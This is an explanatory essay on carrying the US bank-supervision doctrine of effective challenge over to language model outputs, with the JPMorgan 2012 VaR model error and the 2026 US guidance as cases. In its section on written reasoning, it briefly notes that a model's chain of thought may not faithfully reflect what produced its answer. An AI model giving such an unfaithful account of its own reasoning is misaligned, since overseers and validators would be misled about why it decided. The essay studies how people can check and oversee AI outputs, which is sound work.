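# Effective Challenge of Language Model Reasoning: Applying a Bank Supervision Doctrine to AI Outputs

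## What bank supervisors mean by effective challenge

Effective challenge is a practice in US bank supervision in which objective, informed people analyse a model critically, find its limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it a guiding principle in April 2011, in a letter that bankers call SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2011). The agencies had in mind the statistical models that banks use to approve loans, value securities and measure risk. Banks now also use large language models, many of which set out their reasoning in prose before they answer. It looks as though a critic could challenge that prose much as a bank's validators challenge a credit model.

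In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which excludes generative AI. SR 11-7 still gives the fuller account of effective challenge. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017 in nearly the same words. The details below come mostly from the FDIC's version, also titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

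### Models and model risk

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to input data to produce quantitative estimates. An input component brings in data and assumptions, a processing component computes the estimates, and a reporting component puts them into a form that managers can use. The inputs may be partly or wholly expert judgment, as long as the output is quantitative. A spreadsheet that adds up a column falls outside the definition. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners that the agency withdrew in 2026, explains that the sum is certain, whereas a model's output is an estimate and can be wrong even when it is computed correctly.

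Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Supervisors trace it to two causes. A model may contain errors, anywhere from its theory to its code, or a bank may use a sound model for something it does not fit. This misuse can be unintended, because customers or markets may have changed since the model was built. The risk is greater when a model is more complex, its inputs are less certain, it is used more widely, or its use has larger consequences. Supervisors also ask banks to assess their models together, since models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

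### The three conditions

Effective challenge differs from ordinary review in the last part of the definition, which requires that challengers be able to "produce appropriate changes". If nobody acts on a validator's report, the validator has only reviewed the model, however good the report is. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

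Incentives come first because people seldom enjoy or profit from finding fault with a colleague's work. The supervisors say the incentive to challenge is stronger when challengers are separate from the model's developers, pay is well designed, and the corporate culture encourages questions. Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. Banks can tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews are.

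The FDIC text says that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Separate reporting lines support independence but do not prove it. The OCC notes that people who build models and people who validate them tend to have very similar, highly technical skills, so they consult one another informally, which can jeopardise the validators' independence even when reporting lines are separate. Validators still need those skills to challenge the developers' work.

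Competence means technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A reviewer with only technical skill or only business knowledge can miss a serious flaw. A good statistician might approve a credit card model without knowing that, as FDIC examiners point out, people short of money in a recession may pay their secured debts first and their card issuers among the last. A bank can also divide the work by having its own staff check the data and an outside firm check the theory and code.

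Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation, and commitment and support from higher management. Validators need the authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and whoever they report to needs enough standing to get the faults fixed. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until they are resolved. The OCC describes an arrangement for small banks in which one person oversees both development and validation. Disputes between the two groups can go to a management committee, where that person typically does not vote.

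The supervisors suggest judging influence, too, by conduct. A bank can demonstrate it with a pattern of actual cases in which validation led to appropriate changes in a model or its use. This is a better test than job titles, but it is imperfect. A short list of changes might mean that the challengers are weak or that the models are good, and a long list might consist of trivial changes. The list also doesn't show how many faults the challengers missed.

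How strictly to read the word "combination" is open to argument. The monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats effective challenge as an adversarial process that loses its value if any one of the three conditions is missing. The 2011 wording is less strict. It describes incentives as "stronger" under some arrangements than others, so each condition comes in degrees. The strict reading still seems right when a condition is entirely absent, because a challenger who does not look for the fault, cannot recognise it or cannot get it fixed leaves the model unchanged.

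### Why users and developers are not enough

Supervisors welcome challenges from the people who use a model every day, who know the business and notice when outputs look wrong, but they caution against relying on them. Users have little reason to object if the model hardly affects their results, if a correction would hurt their line of business, or if change looks expensive. They focus on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they are less likely to dispute a result that favours them.

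This asymmetry can bias a model even when every complaint the developers act on is valid. Suppose a lending team earns bonuses on the volume of loans it makes. It will object when the model rejects customers who look sound, and some of those objections will be right. It has no similar reason to object when the model approves customers who look doubtful. If the developers respond to every well-founded complaint, each revision makes the model more lenient. The problem is harder to notice when outcomes are favourable, because users may take them as a sign that model risk is low.

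Nobody knows a model better than its developer, and the guidance calls developers an important source of information. But it says a bank cannot rely on them as an objective or sole source on the model's quality. A developer who chose an assumption because it seemed reasonable will probably find it reasonable on a second look. Supervisors accept that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation work, but an independent party must then review that work critically and do further checks.

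### Validation, followed through one scorecard

Banks do most of their effective challenge through validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validation has three elements: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. A credit scorecard, a model banks use to help decide who gets a credit card, illustrates each element. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007, describes how a bank builds one.

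The modeller starts with a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 with good accounts, 1,000 with bad accounts and about 750 whom the bank rejected. For ordinary borrowers, "bad" tends to mean a payment 90 days late or worse, a charge-off or an adverse public record. Statistical analysis then reduces what may be hundreds of characteristics to a few that predict the result, such as past payment record, current debt and time with the present employer. Each possible answer earns points, which add up to a score, and the bank lends to applicants who score at or above a cut-off.

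**Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the design, assumptions and data are justified for the model's use. For the scorecard, a validator would ask whether the sample resembles the people who will apply, since a scorecard built on borrowers with good credit histories is a poor guide to subprime applicants. The validator would also check that the model leaves out factors that the law forbids, such as race. The bank never saw how rejected applicants would have repaid, so modellers fill that gap in the data by assumption, which they call reject inferencing. The validator has to judge whether the assumption is plausible.

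**Ongoing monitoring** begins when the scorecard goes into use. It includes checking that the data and code are still as they should be. The FDIC gives an example involving credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing records. If a lender does not report a customer's credit limit, a bureau's scoring model may use the highest past balance instead. The customer then seems to be using most of the available credit, and the score falls although nothing about the customer has changed. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the bank's scores with those from another model or data source. A disagreement does not prove the scorecard wrong, since the benchmark model's score is also only a prediction. Close agreement is reassuring, but the supervisors warn that it can give false comfort.

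**Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart indicates that 1 in 20 customers with a certain score will become a bad account, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The scorecard might still rank people correctly, with customers with lower scores becoming bad accounts more often than those with higher scores. But the chart understates the risk at that score, so the bank would probably need to recalibrate how it translates scores into risk, and perhaps raise its cut-off as well.

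Before acting, the bank must ask whether the gap could be due to chance. If the true default rate is 1 in 20 and customers default independently of one another, a group of 20 will contain two or more defaults about 26 per cent of the time, and five or more about 0.26 per cent of the time. Defaults are often not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. Even so, outcomes analysis gives the challenger evidence that is hard for a developer to dismiss, but it is slow. The widely used FICO scores, for instance, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months, so a full test takes two years, and the bank has to rely on benchmarking in the meantime.

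### What there is to challenge in a language model

A large language model is a network of numerical weights, often many billions. During training, a computer adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers, whereas a scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time.

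Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Reasoning models use much of that extra computation to write working text, sometimes at great length, in which they try out and compare approaches before settling on an answer. This text is called the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

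Suppose a bank gives a language model a small firm's accounts and correspondence and asks whether to lend. The model writes a page of working and recommends refusing the loan. A challenger could examine three things.

*The answer* is the recommendation to refuse. A challenger can compare it with the judgment of an experienced loan officer, or with what later happens to the firm. But if the bank follows the recommendation, it never learns whether the firm would have repaid, just as a bank using a scorecard never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. For many other tasks, such as summarising a contract, no later event will show whether the output was good, so someone has to judge it, and on more than one criterion. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025), which adapts the elements of validation to generative models, includes the case of a text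 that is complete, relevant and correct but breaks the norms of acceptable language.

*The written reasoning* is the page of working, and a challenger can use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to check it as an argument, by asking whether the figures match the accounts and whether the conclusion follows. An error found this way is real whatever went on inside the model. The other is to treat the page as a record of how the model reached its answer, and to conclude, for example, that the refusal was due to the firm's falling sales and not the owner's surname. That inference holds only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, and experiments have put this in doubt.

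*The computation inside the model* is the arithmetic that turned the documents into the page and the recommendation. Nobody can read it the way one reads a table of points. The OCC noted in 2021 that conceptual soundness may be hard to evaluate for AI because the underlying theory and logic may not be transparent. A bank that uses an outside company's model usually cannot see the weights. For vendor models, the 2011 guidance points banks towards benchmarking and sensitivity analysis, in which a tester changes an input slightly and watches the output. With a language model, a tester could change only the owner's surname and see whether the advice changes.

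In a scorecard, the score is the answer, the list of points is the explanation, and adding up the points is the computation. The three are hardly distinct, so anyone who doubts the explanation can add up the points. A language model's written reasoning can't be checked this way. It resembles the documentation that a validator expects from a developer, but it is another output of the system being examined. If a validator can't rely solely on a developer's account to judge a model's quality, it is hard to see why a model's own account should be enough to judge its answer.

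### Challenging the model or challenging each output

Bank validation mainly tests the model as a whole. According to the FDIC text, back-testing, which compares past forecasts with results, is meant "to test the model, not individual forecast values". Validators examine a model before its first use and after material changes, and the bank reviews it at least once a year. Between these checks, the bank may use the scorecard to decide thousands of applications without anyone looking at each one.

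A loan officer who overrides a score is challenging a single output. Banks treat overrides as exceptions and as evidence about the model. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision. The FDIC's examiners also warn that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score.

Language models upset this division of labour. A scorecard takes the same few inputs each time and returns one number, so its results on past cases are a good guide to how it will perform on the next one. A language model may review a contract one day and a customer complaint the next, and each output contains many separate claims, any of which may be false. Validation can establish that the model errs in, say, 5 per cent of recommendations, but not which ones. Finding those errors requires a person or system to challenge each output, every time the model runs. Influence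 also takes on a different meaning. A challenger of the model needs the power to get it altered, restricted or withdrawn, while a challenger of a single output needs the power to stop or correct that output before anyone acts on it.

With challenge of this second kind, it is also natural to ask for numbers that the 2011 guidance did not require. A challenger's detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that it identifies as flawed, and a false alarm is a flaw reported where there is none. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, a challenger with a detection rate of 80 per cent catches 40 and misses 10. If it also raises a false alarm on one in ten of the 950 sound recommendations, it adds 95 mistaken reports to the 40 correct ones. A manager who investigates all 135 reports and finds that 95 are mistaken may well stop investigating, and the challenger then loses its influence, however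 high its detection rate.

Bank supervisors could judge a validation team by its conduct and its record of changes, because the models it reviewed had parts that could be inspected and eventually produced outcomes. The possible challengers of a language model include employees, outside auditors and other language models, but it is not obvious that any of them combines motive, skill and standing. We therefore need to ask which challengers can meet each of these three conditions for a language model's outputs, and what share of the flawed outputs they catch.

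## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model: how challenge failed on a model that could be inspected

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The trades belonged to the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which a small London group ran for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), the unit that invests the bank's surplus deposits. One trader's positions were so large that the market called him the London Whale. In late January, while the positions were growing, the CIO switched to a new risk model and its reported risk fell by half. The bank's reviewers had approved the model even though one of its formulas was wrong. The model ran on spreadsheets, so anyone with the files could have read that formula.

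A task force of the bank's managers published its *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. The task force had an obvious interest in the findings. JPMorgan Chase conceded in a footnote to its *Form 8-K* (2013), the filing that announced the task force's report, that regulators and others may see the facts differently. The subcommittee was much harsher on senior executives, but the two accounts of the model largely agree.

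### From request to approval

Value-at-risk, or VaR, estimates the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period, usually one day, at a given confidence level. If a one-day VaR at 95 per cent confidence is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, and a unit that exceeds its limit is supposed to cut its positions or get permission to keep them.

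During 2011 a trader in the CIO came to believe that the existing VaR model overstated the portfolio's risk. He had a technical case, because the model poorly captured the tendency of companies to default together. That tendency heavily affects the value of tranches, which are slices of a credit index that absorb losses in a fixed order, and the portfolio held many of them. New capital rules, Basel 2.5, were another reason to rebuild the model. But e-mails the subcommittee collected show that CIO staff also looked forward to a lower VaR and capital charge.

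A mathematician in London who reported to the trader developed the model. According to the task force, he had never developed or implemented a VaR model before, and he did not get all the support he asked for.

The finished model went to the Model Review Group, a team outside the CIO. The reviewers back-tested it against the portfolio's actual daily gains and losses, but only for some of the trading days in a two-month period. The modeller told them the CIO lacked the position data for a longer test. Neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk managers objected.

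Back-testing over two full months would probably have exposed a halved VaR, if the model was already producing one, while a handful of days might not have. Losses should exceed a correct 95 per cent VaR on about two of the 42 or so trading days in two months. If daily results follow a bell curve, they would exceed a VaR half the correct size on about nine. The task force could not establish when the error entered the calculation. If it entered after the review, no back-test at approval could have caught it, and ongoing monitoring would have had to do so.

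In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its limit as well. The chief executive approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, from $125 million to $140 million. Work on the new model had begun months before these breaches, although *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes the model as the CIO's response to them. The breaches made approval urgent. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of pressure from the CIO, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws they could see.

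The reviewers had seen the flaws. Running the model required someone to copy data from one spreadsheet and paste it into another by hand, a process they described as "error prone" and "not easily scalable". They approved the model on 30 January with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation at the same time. The task force concluded that the reviewers had no basis for thinking the CIO could do this that quickly. Afterwards, nobody in the review group or in CIO risk management checked whether the CIO had done it.

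### The spreadsheet error

The new model cut the CIO's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to add risk. Routine reports to the OCC disclosed the breach and the change of model, and the subcommittee criticised the agency for not asking about them at the time.

The bank stopped using the model on 10 May, after mounting losses prompted a review that found problems with it. The worst error was discovered only later. The model needed to measure how much certain rates, including the hazard rate (the chance of default implied by market prices), had changed from one date to the next. The modeller meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

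If a rate rises from 4 per cent to 6 per cent, the difference is 2 and the average is 5, so the change should be 40 per cent. The spreadsheet would divide by the sum, 10, and get 20 per cent. Since the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, every change measured this way is half as large as it should be. The market therefore looks half as volatile as it is, and an estimate of possible losses based on that volatility is too low.

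The task force did not conclude that the factor of two in the formula explained the halving of VaR. It could not tell whether the error affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in the correlation estimates would have offset part of the error. Some of the drop may also have been a legitimate result of a better method. Only the combined effect of the new design and its errors can be measured. In April the bank reported that the CIO's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, and in May, after returning to the old model, it revised that average to $129 million.

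### The three conditions

The 2011 guidance was nine months old when the reviewers approved the model, and it applied to JPMorgan through both the Federal Reserve and the OCC. JPMorgan Chase disclosed that on 14 January 2013 the bank and its parent company entered consent orders with the two agencies over the affair. The OCC's order listed model risk management among the bank's deficiencies. The case therefore shows how a bank carried out the doctrine. JPMorgan had most of the visible parts, including a separate review team, a written approval and a list of required fixes.

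**Incentives.** The developer's incentives were very bad. The developer worked for a trader whose positions the model would constrain, and who had asked for it because he thought the old one was too strict. Supervisors expect this bias from users. The trader's complaint was at least partly valid, which made it harder to resist. The reviewers sat outside the CIO, and nothing in either account suggests that they stood to gain from a lower VaR. But they faced a powerful unit that was in breach of its limit and in a hurry, and separate reporting lines do not protect a reviewer from that pressure.

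**Competence.** The modeller was a capable mathematician who was new to this kind of work. The reviewers correctly identified the manual process as a source of error, but they either missed the specific error, dividing by a sum, or approved a process that later let it in. The mistake is not subtle, and a validator who rebuilt the calculation independently, or worked one rate change through by hand, would have had a good chance of finding it if it was there. The evidence suggests that the reviewers had enough skill to find it but too little time, data or persistence.

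**Influence.** The evidence of failure is strongest for influence. JPMorgan's reviewers identified a significant deficiency in the model and prescribed a remedy, but let the model go into use without it, despite the 2011 guidance on such deficiencies. Nobody checked whether their condition had been met. The CIO's own risk managers were in no position to make up for this. The task force found that the unit's risk function had long been understaffed, and that some of its staff did not feel independent enough of the business to ask hard questions or escalate concerns.

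The bank's repairs focused on the same weakness. According to JPMorgan Chase, a board committee recommended that directors make clear what capabilities, stature and independence they expected of risk staff, and that they receive more systematic reports on model approval and significant model risk. It also wanted the board's risk committee to have a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reported that Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" for the low VaR and said the bank had since strengthened the model review group and re-examined all its VaR models for market risk. A bank can reorganise its committees fairly quickly, but it is harder to find out whether the next reviewer will hold up a model that an important unit badly wants.

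### What the model error did not cause

A wrong VaR figure does not lose money by itself. The losses came from the positions, and the reasons for the positions lay elsewhere.

At the end of 2011 the bank's managers wanted the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted measure of holdings that determines how much capital a bank needs. Selling positions would have been expensive, so the traders instead bought new ones that they expected to offset those they already had. According to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, a trade press article, the bank's own report attributed the loss to this attempt to cut risk-weighted assets while staying profitable. The subcommittee found that the portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion. By then it was too large to sell without moving the market against the bank. On 23 March the head of the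 CIO ordered the traders to stop, and most of the loss came after that.

*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* notes that the traders and their managers also disregarded several risk metrics and limits besides VaR in the same quarter. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisories between January and April. One measure, which the bank used for capital purposes, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss. A risk manager in the CIO wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage".

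A correct VaR would have kept the CIO in breach through February and March and perhaps brought senior managers in sooner. But when the old model did show a breach, the bank raised the limit and waited for the new model, and the people who ignored the other limits might well have ignored this one. The error removed one of several obstacles, and nobody can say how much of the $6 billion it accounts for, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum to a bad validation.

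The traders also valued their own positions too favorably, which made reported losses look smaller, and the bank later cut its first-quarter net income by $459 million. Outcomes analysis of a VaR model depends on the record of daily profits and losses. If the people the model is meant to constrain can influence that record, a faulty model may pass a back-test.

### Evidence from other banks

One failure cannot show how often effective challenge succeeds. When a validator catches an error before a model goes into use, there is usually no loss and no Senate inquiry, so the public record consists mostly of failures. A better test would compare models that went through independent validation with similar models that did not, but there appears to be no good study of that kind. Such a study would be hard to do because the guidance reached large US banks all at once, leaving no obvious comparison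 group. Banks with strong validation teams probably also have better developers, and the most useful records, the validators' reports and the examiners' findings, are confidential.

The closest thing to systematic supervisory evidence comes from the European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models. Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks into the models they used to calculate their capital requirements, and found more than 5,000 deficiencies. The banks had to validate these models themselves and get supervisory approval to use them, so many faults had survived the earlier checks. This is a good argument for further outside review. It is little help in estimating how many faults the banks' validators had already caught, since the investigators saw only those that remained.

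Two studies give some reason to doubt how well validation works. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), compared the VaR forecasts of six large US banks with those of a simple statistical model that used only each bank's past trading results, and found that the banks' more elaborate models did no better. The study predates the 2011 guidance, but supervisors already required banks to validate such models. Matthew Plosser and João Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), studied loans that several banks had made jointly and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. A bank short of capital gains most from a low estimate, so the pattern suggests that this incentive can bias estimates even when models are validated. Neither study measured how good the validators were,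 and the estimates might have been worse without validation.

A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a set of bank models, give the models to validation teams, and count how many errors they found and how many false alarms they raised. No such experiment on bank validators seems to have been published. The case for effective challenge in banking rests on sensible reasoning about incentives and on examples of what happened when challenge was weak. Anyone who extends the practice to language models is using a method whose detection rate in banking is unknown.

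## The 2026 US guidance on generative AI in banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. They cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but gave no figures on how many errors validators catch or miss. The new text is shorter and far less prescriptive. It keeps effective challenge but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as starting a payment, with little human direction). In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems.

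### A narrower and softer rulebook

The 2026 definition of a model adds the word "complex" to the 2011 wording and drops mathematical theory. It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell suggests in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies wanted the guidance to cover fewer systems and to make clear which tools count as models. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran on spreadsheets but would still count, because it applied statistical theory. The step that went wrong was simple arithmetic, however, so a bank would be unwise to treat the exclusion as a reason not to check the arithmetic inside a larger model.

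The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or activities unusual for a community bank. The FDIC had previously used a threshold of $1 billion, and the other two agencies had none.

Banks now rank their models by materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much its output matters to business decisions) with its purpose. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for signs that the model is becoming more important. The guidance includes no independent check of that judgment.

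The 2026 guidance drops several specific instructions, including the annual review of each model, the advice on validators' pay and the yearly approval of model risk policies by boards or their delegates. It also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank explains the model's limits to the people concerned and chooses suitable controls. Such controls need follow-up, which JPMorgan's reviewers neglected in 2012.

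The largest change may be the statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations. Sullivan & Cromwell note that this left banks unsure how supervisors would treat a departure from it. That uncertainty probably gave validators some of the influence that effective challenge requires, because a validator who was losing an argument with a profitable business unit could warn that examiners would object. That warning is now less convincing.

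### Effective challenge in 2011 and 2026

The agencies rewrote almost every clause of the definition.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the guidance | A "guiding principle" | Something that sound model risk management "also involves" |
| Challengers | "Objective, informed parties" | "Objective experts" |
| Task | Identify the model's limitations and assumptions | Evaluate model risk |
| Result | "Produce appropriate changes" | "Effect appropriate changes", from development to ongoing monitoring |
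| Incentives | Separation from developers, well-designed pay, a culture that welcomes questions | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Competence | Technical knowledge, modelling skill, familiarity with the business | "Appropriate expertise" |
| Influence | Explicit authority, stature, support from higher management | "Organizational standing and influence to effect any change" |

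The 2026 guidance leaves the influence requirement mostly unchanged. It gives less detail on competence and no longer explicitly requires challengers to know the line of business, although its term "experts" sets a higher standard than the earlier "informed parties". It describes the challengers' task more broadly, because model risk includes the misuse of a sound model. That description no longer includes identifying limitations and assumptions, but the passage on validation still covers identifying limitations and errors.

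The 2026 text weakens the treatment of incentives the most. The 2011 text explained how a bank could motivate reviewers to find faults, whereas the 2026 text calls only for reviewers who are independent enough to stay objective. A reviewer with no stake in the result can be objective and still not look very hard. The agencies mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators only later, as an example of a conflict of interest that clear roles should address.

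The agencies plainly wrote both definitions with people in mind. A language model that criticises another model's output has no standing in an organisation, so under either definition a person would have to act on what it finds.

The 2026 guidance also states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. The agencies apply this only to validation, and they still want challengers to be sufficiently independent. The idea is not entirely new, since the earlier guidance already judged independence by actions and outcomes, and JPMorgan's experience supports it. The new wording is more accurate than a rule about reporting lines would be, but it is harder to supervise. An examiner can check an organisation chart in an afternoon, but judging rigour requires repeating some of the validators' work or knowing what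 share of errors they catch, which banks don't publish.

### The footnote that excludes generative AI

In one footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." Other kinds of AI remain in scope. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

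The guidance applies to a neural network that estimates the probability of default for loan applications, but not to a language model that is given the same applications, writes a page of reasoning and recommends a decision. The language model does much the same job and is harder to inspect. Even without the footnote, a bank could have argued that a language model's prose is not a "quantitative estimate". Many banks had already taken a similar position, as the dispute over Microsoft's Copilot shows.

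The footnote leaves these systems subject to risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell read it as placing them under the expectations that apply to banks in general. A bank may use its model risk rules for a language model, or it may decide that its rules for software purchases and data security are enough. RealClearMarkets' opinion article *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) describes a stricter position, in which firms have to rely on their existing model risk practices for now.

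The OCC announced in April that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk management, covering generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request asks banks and the public for evidence and usually comes before new guidance. RealClearMarkets noted in May that the request had no timeline, and Quartz (2026) still described it as a plan in June. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

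### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not refer to machines that surpass people. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of such a system, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

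The framework describes what examiners might look at and creates no new expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its recommendations mostly use "may" and "could". Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, since it can alter risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. The OCC plans to update the document regularly.

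Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may well be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Sorting systems by the consequences of failure is more sensible than the approach in SR 26-2, which sets its scope by type of technology and would exclude both systems.

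Sixteen components elaborate the principle. The one on model risk management comes closest to restoring what the April footnote removed. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for the development, use, validation, governance and monitoring of AI systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, its non-determinism (it may answer the same question differently each time) and its reliance on outside suppliers. These considerations are all reasonable, but they can conflict. If a supplier updates its model every few weeks, the bank has a reason to validate more often, but each validation also goes out of date sooner.

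Another component distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves an output or action before the bank uses it. With a *human on the loop*, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions are reversible, and the volume of work.

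Volume can make it impractical for people to approve every reply. If a language model drafts 10,000 replies to customers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one, approving them all would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. One person on the loop could read 240 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Unless something flags the flawed replies, nearly all of them will reach customers before anyone reads them.

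A human in the loop challenges each output and can stop it, which is as much influence as the doctrine could require. The reviewer also needs to be able to recognise a flawed output and have a reason to look for one, and the OCC's terms guarantee neither. The framework sets no requirements, so it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events is useful because a system that performs very well on average can still make a few ruinous mistakes.

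The OCC's framework makes "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" a separate component. It groups this component with testing, documentation and vendor risk under assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. It groups model risk management with the controls themselves. SR 26-2 gives internal audit a similar but less direct role. Auditors generally judge whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective rather than repeat a validation. An auditor who does only this can report that nobody is challenging a language model, but someone else must challenge it. The OCC framework's main principle also applies to that challenge, since uses with higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation".

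### Whether a general-purpose assistant can be validated

Before April, most banks had avoided applying the 2011 rules to Copilot and similar assistants by classifying them as productivity tools, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The AI head of a large global bank told the site, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build applications.

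A serious argument for the exclusion is that an assistant has no single intended use for a validator to test. An employee may ask it to shorten an e-mail and then to explain a clause in a loan agreement. Defenders of the exclusion also object that these models seldom give the same answer twice. This objection is weaker, because a tester can put the same question to a model many times and measure how often it goes wrong.

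Three weeks before the exclusion, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, published a paper proposing that banks classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them formally before deployment. He concedes that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense. He also proposed a library of approved prompts and mandatory human review, and he calls the review the single most important control against false output. Sharma says real testing supports the proposal, but he withheld the results as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors his method would find.

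Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating generative models, including assistants, by default before the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. Large banks can therefore put assistants through validation, but this doesn't show that validation catches many problems.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody claims that a bank can test everything Copilot might do, but a bank can test how well it summarises loan files. A library of approved prompts turns an open-ended assistant into a set of narrower tools that the bank can test one by one, though it also removes some of the flexibility that made the assistant worth buying. The case against validation is therefore good when applied to the underlying model or to casual use, but much weaker when a bank uses a language model for a fixed task that affects customers or money.

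### Whether the exclusion left a gap

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 framework did not suit language models and that the agencies were right to remove it, but objects that they did not replace it. The danger is greatest when agents work in sequence, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input. If five agents each independently introduce an undetected error in 2 per cent of cases, nearly 10 per cent of cases will contain at least one error. The 2011 framework gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but neither was necessarily responsible for the whole sequence. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider how models interact, but not for these systems.

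Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that a group of attorneys general has urged Congress to adopt firmer rules. The banking agencies, by contrast, had placed agentic AI outside their guidance that year.

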